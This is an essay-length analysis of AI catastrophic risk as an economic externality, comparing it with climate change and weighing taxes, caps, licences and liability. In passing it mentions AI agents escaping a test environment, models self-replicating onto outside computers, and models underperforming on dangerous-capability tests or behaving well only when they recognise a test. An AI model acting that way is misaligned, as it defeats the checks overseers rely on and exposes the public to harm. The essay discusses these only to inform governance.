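*Tragedy of the Climate Commons* (Sekeris, 2015) treats climate change as a commons problem, while *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classifies a stable climate as a public good. The second paper sorts goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can be kept from using them. Fish stocks are a common good because one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest, and nobody can easily keep other boats off the ocean. A stable climate differs because one country can enjoy it without taking anything from another.

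The two descriptions are compatible. The atmosphere can take up only so much carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, and every tonne emitted uses some of that capacity. When that capacity runs out, people lose the public good of a stable climate.

Safety from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, as a group of experts meeting in Venice said in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies therefore have a further reason to provide too little of it, since each benefits from the others' precautions even if it takes none itself.

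It is less clear that developers are using up a shared resource. If each release carries an independent chance of catastrophe, they aren't. The first of 200 releases adds 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, and the last adds about 0.13 because the catastrophe may already have happened. Each release imposes a risk on others, which is an externality, but it doesn't make the next release more dangerous, so this isn't a commons problem.

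Accumulating damage does resemble the depletion of a commons. In the earlier example of computer security, repairs restored some of society's tolerance for damage each year, much as fish stocks recover between catches. Early releases used up some of this tolerance without causing a collapse, leaving less for later ones. Public trust may be a similar resource, since a scandal at one company can make people distrust all of them.

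The users of a commons usually suffer when they ruin it, which gives them a reason to agree on limits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can protect a commons under favourable conditions, including small groups, clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. Leading AI developers are a small group and might manage to protect their industry's reputation this way. But most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the group, and the developers have much less reason to bargain on their behalf.

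### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

The prospects for cooperation also depend on how contributions combine. They may add up, as economists had usually assumed, or the smallest or largest contribution may decide the outcome, as Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies these rules to computer systems and uses city walls to illustrate them.

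- Total effort: the strength of a wall depends on the combined work of all its builders.
- Weakest link: attackers climb over the wall at its lowest point, so only that point matters.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* divides global public goods along the same lines, and Resources gives an example of each. Slowing climate change depends on total effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because a single surviving outbreak could have spread the disease again. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help isolate it. That government fell in 1991, and according to the article, the world probably could not repeat the achievement today. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one successful attempt, so a single country could do it for everybody.

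Emissions can fall without every country's help. A reviewer of *Why Cooperate?* points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to prevent this. Eradicating a disease, however, requires small countries to take part too.

Varian shows how much these rules matter. In his model, each person chooses an effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The probability that it works, P, rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less. Suppose there are n identical people. Under total effort, P depends on X, the sum of everyone's efforts. Each person stops when their own gain from one more unit equals its cost, so v·P′(X) = c. The best total for the group satisfies n·v·P′(X) = c, because all n people gain from every unit. If risk falls exponentially with effort at rate k, as in the testing-time model, the combined effort is too low by (1/k)·ln(n). With ten people and k at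 0.1 a week, the shortfall is 23 weeks.

Under the weakest-link rule, the gap can disappear. Extra effort helps only if everyone provides it. If each person's effort is x, an extra unit from everyone brings a total gain of n·v·P′(x) at a total cost of n·c. The n cancels out, so the level of effort that is best for society is also best for each person, provided the others match it. But nobody gains by doing more than the others, so everyone can also get stuck at a low level.

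Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly supported this. If AI safety follows the weakest-link rule, a developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do is more believable, because slowing down when they do is in its interest. By contrast, a country that promises to cut emissions if others do can still gain by breaking its promise.

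Varian's encouraging result for identical people leaves out everyone who isn't contributing. If ten developers together bore only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, even their best agreement would leave each of them 23 weeks short of what society wants. Developers also differ. Varian finds that under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is, so reliability falls as more participants join.

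### What one developer's restraint is worth

Containing a dangerous AI system may depend on the weakest link, the least careful company. In the extreme case, if a system could copy itself onto outside computers and nobody could remove it, one careless company would undo the precautions of all the others. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 and did limited damage, so a failure at the weakest link need not be catastrophic.

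Small independent risks fall between the weakest-link and total-effort rules. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, study such intermediate cases, which they call "weaker link". Suppose five developers each have a model with an initial risk of 1 per cent. Four test for 62 weeks and the fifth releases its model at once. The total risk is slightly over 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the fifth. Another week of testing by one of the first four would lower the total by about 0.0002 percentage points, while a week of testing by the fifth would lower it by about 0.095 points, nearly 500 times as much.

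A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a country that cuts its emissions by a million tonnes makes a small but real contribution even if its neighbours do nothing. The effect of an AI company's restraint can be much larger or much smaller, depending on the company. One that is already careful may achieve very little by becoming more careful, while persuading the least careful company to test at all could remove most of the danger.

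Some safety work follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception, everyone can use it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might provide this kind of safety for its own benefit, whatever others do. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) likewise distinguishes AI problems that depend mainly on one actor's effort from those that need many contributors.

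But developers also have to use the discovery, so the weakest-link problem returns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them.

### What it takes to reduce the danger

Misaligned AI may be easier to address than climate change in one respect, because a developer can reduce its residual risk by testing the same model for longer and can still sell the model afterwards. Burning coal always produces carbon dioxide, so large cuts in emissions require a different source of energy.

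Blomquist and colleagues describe a complication that has no close parallel in climate policy. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and some requires AI that is already highly capable. A company may therefore have to build a more dangerous system to learn how to make such systems safe, whereas developing solar panels doesn't require building a larger coal plant.

### Measuring contributions and tracing harm

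Researchers can estimate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns and compare them, in tonnes, with those of a car or a country. AI risk has no such common unit. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the think tank IAPS, says that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

Measuring a small risk from experience takes many releases. If each release carried a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a two in three chance of getting through 200 releases without one. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.2 per cent, one would need about 1,500 releases without a catastrophe, even if they were all independent and equally risky. Climate change is different because temperatures rise as emissions accumulate, whereas a series of risky releases looks the same as a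 series of safe ones until a catastrophe happens.

Harm from AI can be easier to trace than harm from climate change. A family whose house has flooded can't tell whose emissions were responsible, because all emissions mix in the atmosphere. An AI failure may leave logs that lead to a particular model and developer. OpenAI's review of its own agents' activity shows that tracing can work, though outsiders may depend on the developer to investigate and tell them what it finds. A failure that spread through many systems would be harder to trace, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no one to trace it.

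Emissions are easy to measure, but the harm they cause is hard to trace to particular emitters. The risk that a single AI release will be disastrous is hard to measure, although the resulting harm may be easy to trace to that release. Gradual damage from many AI systems could be hard both to measure and to trace. A decline in public trust, for example, would have many causes other than AI. These differences affect which remedies could work.

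### Delay, reversal and the time to act

Emissions do much of their harm decades later, often to people in other countries. An AI catastrophe could happen within days of a release, and the developer could be among the victims. But the slow erosion of human control could take as long as climate change, or longer.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so ending emissions doesn't quickly undo the warming they have caused. AI deployments can be either easier or harder to reverse than emissions. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, which no emitter can do with exhaust gas, but an open-weight release becomes permanent once enough people have copies.

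Emissions are easier to govern because they accumulate slowly. Bostrom writes that greenhouse gases take time to reach dangerous levels, that governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and that it is tolerable if a few escape. These conditions may not hold for an AI release that could cause a catastrophe on its own. Regulators would have to act beforehand, and missing a single developer might be enough to allow the catastrophe.

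International institutions have rarely worked quickly. Sekeris recalls that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set only modest goals and left out the biggest polluters, and that talks on a stronger agreement broke down in Copenhagen in 2009. Those 12 years were a small part of the history of global warming, but in September 2026 Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if it took five times that long, there would be little time to negotiate a treaty.

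Bostrom warns that people could recognise a vulnerability only shortly before it must be stopped, or even after that point. Governments must agree that there is a problem, then settle on a solution, work out the details and set up institutions. A country that agreed at the start may change its mind before the last one joins.

The small number of frontier developers could speed up coordination, because an agreement among a few companies and the governments of the countries where they operate would cover most of the danger at first. Blomquist and colleagues add that this concentration leaves safety decisions to a few governments and companies, although many other countries use the systems they build. Having fewer parties may not make agreement easier, however. During the Cold War, only two superpowers had to agree on most of the nuclear arsenals, and both accepted that the danger was real,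 yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. IAPS also considers AI more deeply entangled than climate change in geopolitical tensions and national interests.

### Which AI risks resemble emissions

Misaligned AI deployment most resembles greenhouse gas emissions when the damage builds up gradually across many deployers. Each deployer has an ordinary reason to act, none makes much difference alone, and nobody knows how much total damage would cause a catastrophe. The likeness is weaker when a few suppliers can correct the fault for everyone. There is also no unit, like the tonne for emissions, for measuring what each deployer contributes.

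A race in which a few companies release frontier models with appreciable chances of catastrophe is much less like emissions. The companies, like emitters, have ordinary motives and harm outsiders, but each company is powerful, the risk depends most on the least careful one, and a single release can cause a catastrophe. Bostrom is right to classify such a race as Type-2a.

Open-weight models could eventually create a danger that fits neither category. If many people could deploy a system, and each deployment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million independent deployments would carry a total risk of 63 per cent. There would be as many actors as in climate change, but the world could not tolerate a few of them escaping control. Mathematically, this would resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes", in which disaster becomes likely because so many people have the means to cause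 it, except that nobody would need to want the destruction.

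## Taxing or capping the risk

When many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, governments usually tax the harm or limit it. Bostrom finds several other responses to a Type-2b vulnerability weak, including individual caution and greater altruism. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can gain time, but he doesn't expect this to solve a long-lasting problem.

Bostrom is more hopeful about governments. But a state that could perfectly enforce any environmental rule would still need enough other states to adopt it, and some would rather leave the emissions cuts to others. A global institution could compel them all, though he warns that if the wrong ideology or interest group captured it, the capture might be permanent.

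Part of this applies to AI. If thousands of deployers each weaken computer security slightly, a government can charge them afterwards, as it can polluters, and can tolerate missing a few. But it has to prevent every release that could cause a catastrophe on its own. Bostrom also makes an exception for harmful behaviour that is very hard to observe, which might require much closer surveillance, and an undertested model is harder to detect than smoke from a factory. The problem of free-riding states applies fully to AI.

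### A charge on residual risk

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct a market in which people don't pay for the harm they do to others. A Pigouvian tax equals that harm. In the testing-time model, a company that releases a model with residual risk p expects to bear s·L·p of the loss from a catastrophe, and everyone else bears the remaining (1 − s)·L·p. The right tax is therefore (1 − s)·L per unit of residual probability, which makes the company's expected cost

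c·t + s·L·p + (1 − s)·L·p = c·t + L·p

A tax equal to the expected loss to others makes the company's expected cost the same as society's, so the company chooses to test for as long as society would want. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion and the company would bear 1 per cent of it, the tax is $99 billion for each percentage point of risk.

| Weeks of testing | Residual risk | Cost of testing | Tax |
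|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none | $99 billion |
| 16 | 0.2% | $0.3 billion | $20 billion |
| 62 | 0.002% | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The 46 weeks of testing that the company would otherwise skip now save it nearly $20 billion in tax, far more than they cost.

A company that responds this way never pays very much. It stops testing when another week would cost as much as it saves in tax. At that point k·L·p = c, so the expected harm, L·p, is c/k, or $200 million. If the possible catastrophe were forty times worse, the tax rate would be about forty times higher, but the company would test for longer and its bill would be about the same. The tax is also due before any catastrophe, so a company can't escape it by going bankrupt afterwards.

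Rivalry makes the necessary charge much larger. If it multiplies the company's cost of delay by m, the charge must rise to (m − s)·L. When m is five, that is $499 billion per percentage point. The lower charge would be enough if all the rivals held back together, since none would lose customers by waiting. But a tax on every company doesn't guarantee this, because even if they all tested for a year, each could still gain by releasing its model a week before the others.

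Even an inexact rate can do a lot of good. If the regulator sets it ten times too low, at $9.9 billion per percentage point, a company without close rivals still tests for 40 weeks, and its residual risk falls from 0.2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. At ten times the correct rate, it tests for 85 weeks. In this example, the low rate costs society about $1.2 billion compared with the ideal, and the high rate only $0.3 billion. This favours setting the rate high when in doubt, though less strongly if delay also deprives users of something valuable.

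### Why carbon is easier to tax

All of this assumes that the regulator can measure the residual risk of each release, which nobody can do. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives this as a reason why a tax suits carbon but not AI risk. Economists can estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, although they disagree about the amount. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the danger.

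In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that two AI systems of the same size, unlike two equal amounts of carbon dioxide, may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how careful their developers were. He wants to tax misalignment, not AI in general. He also says that if regulators could judge a system's risk in advance, they could just decide whether to allow it, though a tax might still be useful because they would be unsure of the system's benefits.

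A charge that doesn't fall with testing gives companies no reason to test for longer. Suppose the regulator charges $1 billion for every release without trying to measure its risk. Some companies will release fewer models, but a company that has decided to go ahead owes the same whether it tests for 16 weeks or 62, so it stops at 16. If companies release half as many models as before, the total risk roughly halves, whereas the ideal tax cuts the risk from each release by 99 per cent.

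Weil acknowledges that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the size of the risk. A rule requiring outside tests, for example, depends on a judgement that the tests are worth their cost, but that judgement can be rough, and one rule can cover the whole industry. A Pigouvian tax requires a numerical estimate of the risk for each release, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will dispute it.

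Developers' optimism also makes a tax harder to design. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited group of users. The developer tends to be more optimistic than the public about harm to outsiders, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. Charging for actual damage fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Charging in advance for expected damage can correct the decision about full release, but may lead the developer to experiment on too many people first.

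The testing-time model shows roughly how large the first problem is. Suppose a company had to pay for all the harm it caused and could afford to. If the true initial risk were 1 per cent but the company believed it was 0.2 per cent, it would test for 46 weeks instead of 62. Without any charge, the same company would release its model at once. The charge would therefore lead to most of the testing society wanted, even from a company that underestimated the risk fivefold, but only if the company expected to pay.

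### Taxing something measurable instead

If nobody can measure the risk, a government could tax something related to it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey such taxes for harms ranging from higher electricity bills to catastrophe. They think taxes have practical advantages. Companies already know how to file and pay them, governments know how to audit them, and the U.S. Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority when other laws would need more votes. But they concede that any estimate of the probability or expected harm of a catastrophe is speculative.

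Computing power is the most obvious thing to tax. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of calculations each company performs and another on tokens, the fragments of text that AI systems produce and companies sell. The paper's goal is to make AI more efficient, and these taxes suit that goal. They are less suited to reducing catastrophic risk, because a company could respond by building an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations.

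A computing tax could shorten testing, since automated tests and monitoring also use computing. If the tax raised the weekly cost of testing by a tenth, a company in the testing-time model would stop testing about a week sooner. The government could exempt computing used for safety, but then companies would have a reason to call more of their work safety research.

Each basis leaves developers some way to lower the bill without lowering the risk.

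| What the government taxes | How a developer could avoid the tax |
|---|---|
| Models trained with more than a set amount of computing | Stay just below the limit, or use more efficient methods |
| Tokens sold to customers | Use the most capable models inside the company |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Make the model perform badly during the tests |
| Failed safety evaluations | Run fewer evaluations, or train the model to pass known ones |
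| Reported incidents | Look less hard for incidents, or report fewer |

Faivre and Cen say size-based thresholds are brittle because companies can restructure their products to stay below them. Limits on training compute also go out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold amount would be as capable as one trained at the threshold today.

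A tax on failed evaluations would be tied more closely to the danger, but it would penalise companies for finding faults. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so it would have paid nothing for that fault. A government could reduce this problem by letting outside evaluators choose the tests and keep some of them secret. The results would still be hard to turn into a probability of catastrophe, and a system that recognised a test could behave well during it.

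Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models. Profits are much easier to measure than risk, and such a tax falls on the companies that gain most from frontier AI. But it wouldn't make them test for longer, as Faivre and Cen in effect accept when they say that profit taxes don't price particular harms. A 30 per cent tax on profits removes 30 per cent of what a company would lose by waiting and 30 per cent of what it would lose if a catastrophe destroyed its business, and in the testing-time model these two effects cancel out.

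The revenue could also fund the evaluation of AI models. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that does this work, up to $10 million, a twentieth of the $200 million that one careful company would owe under the ideal tax. Better-funded evaluators might eventually measure risk well enough for governments to tax it directly. A government can raise money for them without knowing the residual risk of any model.

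Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee that entitles them to continue. This is not a problem with a correct Pigouvian tax, because a company that pays the full expected cost and still wants to proceed is probably creating more value than harm. But a tax based on a crude proxy may be far below the harm. Money raised before a catastrophe also cannot undo it, so the tax is worth having only if it changes what companies do or pays for someone to restrain them.

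### Charging by use

A government might find it easier to rank uses of AI by danger than to rank AI models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster but might prove disastrous. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back. A sector should adopt it when

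α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The brackets contain the loss in that event: the old output the sector would forgo, plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

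Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if so, it would arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten quiet years, their estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and after twenty to about 3 per cent. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where damage would be smallest and spread to others as confidence grows.

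Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. As g_N approaches ρ, the last term in the brackets becomes very large, because the damage grows with the technology's power. A short delay also gives up little of the total benefit when most of that benefit lies far in the future.

Without government intervention, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector can correct this completely, but a uniform tax generally can't. If separate taxes are impractical, the government can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

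This approach suits the Type-2b part of the problem, where the danger comes from many deployers. A regulator could charge nothing for an AI agent that drafts letters and a great deal for one that runs part of a power grid, without estimating the residual risk of either. The approach helps much less against a frontier model that could escape onto outside computers, because such a model could do the same damage whichever sector first deployed it.

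In the model, years without a disaster are evidence of safety, which may also be too optimistic. The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a constant rate. If AI slowly erodes security or human control, with little visible harm at first, ten years without a disaster would be poor evidence of safety.

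### Prices or limits

A government that can't calculate a good tax might do better to set a cap. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared taxes and caps when companies know their own costs but the regulator doesn't. A tax fixes the price of doing harm but leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount of harm but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

Weitzman's result depends on how fast two things change. Let b be the rate at which each further unit of harm becomes more damaging, g the rate at which each further unit of reduction becomes more expensive, and σ² the variance of companies' marginal costs as the regulator sees them. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is then

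σ²·(g − b)/(2g²)

The tax is better when g is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that when costs are relatively flat, a small error in the price causes a large and harmful change in quantity.

The earlier example of AI releases that weaken computer security shows when a cap is safer. At 50 releases a year, the damage levelled off at 250 units, below the 300 that society could withstand. Suppose the regulator sets a tax that it expects to limit releases to 50 a year, but companies value them more than it thought and make 65. The damage then rises towards 325 units and passes 300 in the twelfth year. A cap of 50 prevents this, however much companies value the releases. Twelve years gives the regulator time to notice and raise the tax, so the cap's advantage is greatest when damage is hard to see or builds up quickly.

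When the chances of catastrophe are small and independent, each additional 0.01 percentage points of risk adds about as much expected harm as the last. So b, the slope of marginal harm, is close to zero, and Weitzman's argument favours a tax if the regulator can measure the risk. Under a tax, companies that can test cheaply would reduce their risk the most.

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't by itself favour a cap either. It drops out of Weitzman's formula unless damage tends to be high when companies' costs are also high. Suppose the threshold for a collapse in computer security could be anywhere from 200 to 400 units with equal probability. Each unit in that range then adds half a percentage point to the chance of collapse, so expected damage rises steadily instead of jumping at a known threshold of 300. This weakens one argument for a cap, although the same kind of uncertainty destroyed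 cooperation in the experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg described earlier.

The case for a cap under uncertainty is stronger if a government cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can learn about a technology either by expanding its use or by waiting. Expansion may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting postpones its benefits. They find that a limit on how fast the technology grows, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combines a fixed tax on risky research with a firm quota on experiments.

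A limit on speed also solves a problem that the tax does not, because it can hold every rival back equally. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successors, and a government could require a similar wait before release. In the testing-time model, a company with close rivals releases its model immediately, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it had to wait 90 days and used the time for testing, the risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Society's expected loss would fall from $100 billion to about $28 billion, and the delay would cost less than $0.3 billion. The regulator would need a way to find out when training had finished. A company could still waste the time, but testing would no longer make it fall behind.

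A licence goes further by letting the regulator refuse a release. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend one with two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm at once or must test it on a group of a specified size, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone knowing the developer's private beliefs. They compare the scheme to the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since set up similar sandboxes.

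Their result assumes that a trial is reversible, meaning that withdrawing the algorithm ends its effects. This is usually true of a financial product, but not of an open-weight model, and it may not be true of agents that can access external computers during a trial. A licence for such systems would have to begin with secure testing, before any customers were involved.

The economist Joshua Gans takes nearly the opposite view, concluding that in many scenarios measures taken after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than restrictions in advance. They let a government act on what it has learned instead of guessing. That is a good reason to prefer them for limited harms, but a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay damages requires some control in advance.

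### What carbon prices and the Montreal Protocol achieved

Experience with emissions suggests that imperfect charges still change behaviour. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 schemes, including both taxes and tradable permits. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, even though most had low prices. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21 per cent, or from 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

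These cuts are useful but far from enough to stop warming. In *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025*, the World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading systems, which together covered only about 28 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Finland had introduced the first carbon tax 35 years earlier.

A 15 per cent reduction would help even less with AI risk if the danger came from many independent releases. In the example of 200 releases that each carried a 0.2 per cent risk, cutting each risk by 15 per cent would lower the total risk only from 33 to about 29 per cent. A tax on AI risk might do much better, because testing can cut an AI system's risk a hundredfold in the testing-time model. But the tax would have to reward testing, and nobody yet knows how to calculate a tax that does.

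The Montreal Protocol of 1987 relied on limits and was far more successful. It required rich countries to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons within about a decade. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out, and gave poorer countries more time and money to comply. Every country eventually joined, and production of the original chemicals has almost ended.

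It helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, because governments could regulate them instead of everyone who owned a refrigerator. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and stood to profit from selling substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave those countries a reason to join.

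Frontier AI has a similar bottleneck today, and some of its leading companies are also asking for common rules. A cap on what a few developers may release would be much easier to enforce than a tax on millions of deployers. But most people gave up little under the Montreal limits, because a refrigerator works about as well with a different gas. By contrast, a company that agrees to delay a powerful AI model may lose a large part of its market, and its government may fear losing a military advantage.

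Cheating is also easier to detect with emissions than with AI training. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Monitoring stations had picked up the gas, so nobody had to inspect every factory. Secretly training an AI model would leave no such trace, although the developer's electricity use and purchases of specialised chips might reveal it.

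### When only some countries act

A country that taxes AI risk bears the cost of the delay alone, but the whole world shares the added safety. Suppose one country would suffer a quarter of the $10 trillion loss and bears the full cost of its company's delays. If it acted only in its own interest, it would want 48 weeks of testing instead of 62. The residual risk would be 0.008 per cent, which is much better than if the company made the decision. A country that would suffer only 1 per cent of the loss would choose 16 weeks, the same as the company did.

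So free-riding is a smaller problem if the leading developers are in large countries, as they are now. Rivalry between those countries could undo much of this benefit. If fear of falling behind made each week of delay five times as bad for the larger country, it would want a delay of only 32 weeks.

Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could also move investment, training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that most national AI regulation has the same weakness. This kind of leakage weakens a carbon policy but doesn't necessarily defeat it. If a country cut its emissions by 100 tonnes and 15 of them reappeared abroad, global emissions would still fall by 85 tonnes.

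Leakage of AI risk could be much worse than carbon leakage. Suppose five companies each release a model with a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 1 per cent. If a tax made four of them reduce their risk to 0.002 per cent, the total would fall to about 0.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the fifth. But if the fifth were in an untaxed country and hurried to take the others' customers, it might release its model untested, with a 1 per cent risk. The total would then return to about 1 per cent, even though the other four had spent a year on testing.

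In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club to stop countries from free-riding. Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price and impose a uniform tariff on all goods from countries that don't join. In his model of 15 world regions, no stable agreement achieved more than minimal cuts without a penalty. Tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough at $100 a tonne.

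The second result is discouraging for AI, because the penalty has to exceed what a country gains by staying out of the club. A government that expects a year's lead in AI to decide its economic or military position will not give up that lead to avoid a small tariff. A club might have more influence if its members controlled something that AI developers need, such as advanced chips, but only until outsiders could make their own.

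Border charges are narrower. Since January 2026, the European Union's scheme has applied to imports of steel, cement and several other carbon-intensive goods, so that foreign producers face a cost similar to that of European ones. A country could likewise charge for every AI model its residents use, wherever the developer is based. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate than computing. Few large developers would want to give up the American or European market, so either government, acting alone, could influence companies based elsewhere.

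A border charge would be harder to apply to AI than to steel. Steel importers can report the emissions from making the steel, and customs officers can stop it at a port. For foreign AI, a regulator would have to estimate the risk, and residents could download an open-weight model without paying the charge. A foreign model could also cause a catastrophe even if it had no customers in the country that imposed the charge.

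## Making developers liable for harm

A government that taxes AI risk has to measure the danger before a release. Under liability, most of that work can wait until somebody suffers harm. The victim then sues, a court works out the loss, and the company that caused it pays. A company that expects this has a reason to be careful from the start, even if it is never sued. Most such claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

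In the testing-time model, a company would test for the 62 weeks that society would want if it had no close rivals, had to pay for all the harm it caused, and could afford to. No regulator would need to know the residual risk. Weil, a law professor who once campaigned for a carbon tax, thinks liability suits AI better than a tax because victims can often trace the harm to a particular system. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also want liability to be the main way of regulating AI.

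### What negligence and strict liability reward

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. American courts apply strict liability to both because they are uncommon activities that can do great harm even when people are careful.

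The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A court that applied this test perfectly to the original example would require 62 weeks of testing, because every week up to then saves more than the $20 million it costs. The company would owe nothing for an accident if it had spent the required $1.2 billion on testing, but would pay for all the harm if it had stopped early, so it would choose 62 weeks, just as it would under strict liability.

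After 62 weeks, $200 million of expected harm remains, which the company bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. Suppose the release is worth $100 million to the company after it has paid for testing, and nothing to anyone else. The company would cancel the release under strict liability, but under negligence it would go ahead, even though society would lose $100 million on average.

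In the AXRP interview, Weil compares negligence claims against AI developers to a case where a driver hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. They would be equally unlikely to ask whether a company should have built an AI model at all. If the danger comes from the number of releases, each made with reasonable care, negligence law does little to reduce it.

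Strict liability can also stop releases that society would want. If the same release brought $300 million of benefits to people who didn't pay for it, it would be worth having, but the company would still cancel it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence partly because that rule gives more weight to such benefits. Weil would rather have governments subsidise useful AI directly than let developers impose risks on other people for free. He has a point, since freedom from liability is worth more to a company the more dangerous its product is, however useful the product may be. But his solution depends on governments choosing the right projects to subsidise.

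Courts will rarely know how much testing would have been enough. Someone who sues for negligence has to name a precaution the company should have taken, and Weil thinks this will often be very hard when nobody knows how to make powerful systems safe. Strict liability avoids both problems because the company is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. It also gives companies a reason to look for new precautions, whereas under negligence they need only adopt established ones.

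Industry standards make negligence easier to prove because courts treat a failure to follow them as strong evidence of carelessness (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way, because American courts consider whether a practice is reasonable, not just whether it is common. In 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost cargo because the boats had no working radios, though few tugs carried them. If every AI company cut its testing to 16 weeks, a court could still find that too short.

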